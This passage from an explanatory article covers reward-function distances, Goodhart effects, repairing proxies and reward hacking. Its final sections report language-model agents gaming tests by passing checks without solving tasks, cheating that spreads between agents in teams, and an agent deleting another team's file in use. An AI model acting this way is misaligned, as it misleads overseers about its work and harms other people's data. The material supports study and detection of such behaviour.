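- R2: (0.71, −0.71, 0)
- R3: (0.71, 0, −0.71)

R1 and R3 coincide, so their distance is 0. The straight-line distance between R1 and R2 is 1, which becomes 0.5 after halving to make the maximum possible distance 1.

Two reward functions can be 0.5 apart whether or not they share an optimum. The reward function (1, 2, 0) is also exactly 0.5 away from R1, but its best action is B. Conversely, sharing optimal policies hardly limits the distance. Suppose there are 50 copies of B and 50 copies of C. One reward function gives 1 for A, 0.99 for every B and 0 for every C, and another swaps the rewards for B and C. Always choosing A is the only optimal policy under both, yet the distance is 0.99.

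### What the distance guarantees

Suppose someone replaces policy π₁ with π₂ because π₂ does at least as well under R₂. Skalse and colleagues prove that the resulting loss under R₁ is limited by

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant that depends on the environment and the version of STARC, but not on the reward functions. A matching lower bound, with another constant L, says that some switch of this kind really does lose at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂). A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Skalse and colleagues also prove that any other distance with both bounds can differ from STARC by at most constant factors.

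For R1 and R2, the worst switch is from an even mixture of A and B to always choosing C. The return under R2 stays at 1, but the return under R1 falls from 1.5 to 0, a drop of 75% of the range from 0 to 2. Because the guarantee covers all pairs of policies, it accounts for this drop, which comparing only the two optima would miss.

EPIC's upper bound on the loss multiplies the distance by the size of the rewards. The rewards can be very large even in an environment where the policies' returns barely differ, so a loss that is small relative to the rewards may be most of what the agent could have gained. EPIC also gives no lower bound on the loss, because the distance can be positive for two reward functions that rank all policies the same way under any dynamics.

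Skalse and colleagues tested how well the distances predict regret by comparing 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance that used the same norm. A different norm raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. The test calculated regret using only optimal policies, so it would have counted a pair like R1 and R2 as harmless. As a result, probably no distance that reflects the whole policy order could have correlated perfectly with regret.

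Calculating a STARC distance exactly is practical only in small environments. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance from samples, on a scale where opposite reward functions are 2 apart. They estimated that a potential-shaped copy of the true reward was 0.90 from the original, although the correct distance is 0. Their estimated distances from the true reward were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The order is right, so the estimates could still help someone choose between candidate rewards, but a single estimate of 0.9 would be little help in judging how safe a proxy is.

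### When pursuing a proxy starts to hurt

In the training run, the true return, as measured by R1, fell first and recovered later. The more familiar worry is that optimizing a proxy will raise the true return at first and then lower it. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how optimising a proxy affects the true return in small grids, trees and random environments. For each environment, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and built ten proxies that moved gradually from it to the other. They then optimised each proxy more and more strongly, by making an entropy-regularised or Boltzmann-rational agent less random, and recorded the true return. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true return ended lower than it had been at some earlier point. This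 percentage depends on how they drew the rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail. The effect was milder for short-sighted agents.

Two reward functions with the same optimal policies can't produce a drop of this kind, because any policy that is optimal under the proxy is also optimal under the true reward. The cases in the 19.3% therefore involve proxies with at least one optimal policy that isn't optimal under the true reward.

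A method that always moves the visit counts in the direction that improves the proxy fastest travels in a straight line until it hits the boundary of the polytope, then continues along the boundary. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the first stretch from an interior starting point improves both. After the turn, the path follows only the part of the proxy's direction that lies along the boundary. This part may point away from the true reward, so further improving the proxy can lower the true reward.

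Suppose R1 is the proxy and the agent starts by choosing the three actions equally often. The table shows the path and its scores under two possible true reward functions, each 60° from R1.

| Stage | A | B | C | Return under R1 | If (1, 2, 0) is true | If R2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path reaches the boundary | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
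| Proxy's optimum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Up to the boundary, it doesn't matter which of the two reward functions is the true one. After that, the agent trades B for A, which maximizes R2 but undoes all the earlier progress under (1, 2, 0).

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop. The designer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop as soon as the gain in proxy return per unit of distance that the visit counts travel falls below

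sin θ × (the length of the proxy's reward vector within the polytope)

Once the gain falls below this threshold, further training would lower the return under some possible true reward function within the angle θ. In the example, the gain is 1.41 per unit on the first stretch and 0.71 on the second. With θ = 60°, the threshold is 0.87 × 1.41 ≈ 1.22, so training stops at the boundary. Stopping there is ideal if the true reward function is (1, 2, 0), but if it is R2, the agent needlessly gives up a third of the achievable return. A designer who knew that the angle was below 30° could safely continue to A.

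The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it also reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. If the designer's limit θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and the outcome can be as bad as with no rule. A limit that is too large only makes training stop earlier than necessary. For these reasons, Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a drop is essential.

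Gao and colleagues (2023) had earlier found the same rise and fall when they trained language models against learned reward models. The fall was less pronounced when the reward model was larger or trained on more data.

### Repairing a proxy

An alternative to stopping early is to correct the proxy where it is wrong. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, add a learned correction g(s, a, s') to the designer's proxy. In each round they train a policy on the current reward, collect preferences between its trajectories and those of a fixed reference policy, and refit the correction to these preferences. Their training objective leaves the proxy unchanged where it already agrees with the preferences. Where the proxy disagrees, the objective favours lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising that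 of the better one, because most known hacks come from proxies that set some rewards too high.

They tested the method on four tasks that other researchers had designed to provoke reward hacking:

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Behaviour it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health to save money |
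| Controlling automated cars on a motorway | Rewards average speed | Cars block the on-ramp so that nobody can join |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | Tomatoes look watered from the sprinkler's square | Never waters all the tomatoes |

In each task, the best policy for the proxy gets less than the maximum true return, so the proxy and the true reward don't have the same optimal policies. The failures are therefore more severe than any that R1 and R2 could cause for a perfect maximiser.

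The repaired rewards matched or beat every alternative method on all four tasks, usually with far fewer comparisons. Even a randomly initialised reference policy worked. But the comparisons came from a simulation with access to the true reward, so the experiments don't show how well the method handles the less regular mistakes of real people.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that, once the trained policy stops changing from one round to the next, the repaired reward and the true reward are unhackable over a set of two policies, the trained one and the reference. Because the set is so small, this result is consistent with the theorem that rules out almost all unhackable pairs. The proof assumes error-free comparisons, which the experiments didn't have. It guarantees only that the trained policy is at least as good as the reference, and doesn't cover a third policy that further training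 might produce. When the researchers trained for longer on the repaired rewards, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task.

### Language models that pass the test without doing the task

The most common examples of reward hacking today involve language models that work as agents on programming and computer tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines the behaviour as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The reward functions "pass the tests" and "solve the task" share some optimal policies but not all, because a cheat can pass the tests without solving the task. They are also a hackable pair, since a change of policy can raise the return under one and lower it under the other. A policy that produces a correct program half the time and a crash half the time has a return of 0.5 under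 both. Switching to a policy that always cheats raises the return under "pass the tests" to 1 and lowers it under "solve the task" to 0.

A model that can't solve the task can't reach the optimum that the rewards share. It can only cheat or submit code that crashes, and a reward for passing the tests favors cheating. A weak model is therefore more likely to cheat on a hard task than on an easy one, even if the checks are equally flawed.

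One way to detect such cheats is to keep some tests hidden. *EvilGenie* (2025) gives agents programming problems together with the testing script and most of the test cases, which they can read and edit. It holds back a random 30% of the cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. A program that looks up the expected answers passes the visible tests but normally fails the hidden ones. The hidden tests therefore separate two kinds of program that earned the same reward on the visible tests, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun. Efroni instead plants automatically recognisable hacks in the tasks, since human inspectors and language-model judges can both miss cheating.

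The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, gives the most recent comparison between models. Its reward hacking figure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and each variant runs five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The table shows some of the results from early December 2026.

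| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gray Swan counts more than score tampering as reward hacking. In one case Faisal describes, an agent told to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Deleting only unused files would have met the same target, so here too there were both good and bad ways to satisfy the instruction.

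Rates of reward hacking vary so much between tests that no single figure describes a model. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites the evaluator METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity problems whose solutions an agent could sometimes find online or in the test equipment. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time but legitimately only 26.1% of the time, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Earlier audits of similar problems found shares of 0.3% and 3.4%.

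Kouremetis also tested whether instructions reduce cheating. Telling the models not to cheat, listing what was forbidden and threatening automatic failure reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some problems by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more under at least one instruction than with none. Some of the cheating moved from searching the web to probing the test equipment. In terms of reward functions, an instruction that lists forbidden methods gives those methods a lower reward than honest solutions, but unlisted ways of cheating still earn the same reward as honest solutions.

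Whether an agent cheats also depends on what it sees other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents read that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. That instruction comes close to stating the proxy as the goal, so the figure may overstate how often agents cheat when they know what the user wants. The instruction is a weaker explanation for the effect of seeing others cheat. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A model can therefore cheat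 rarely when tested alone but often in a team, even with the same task and checks.
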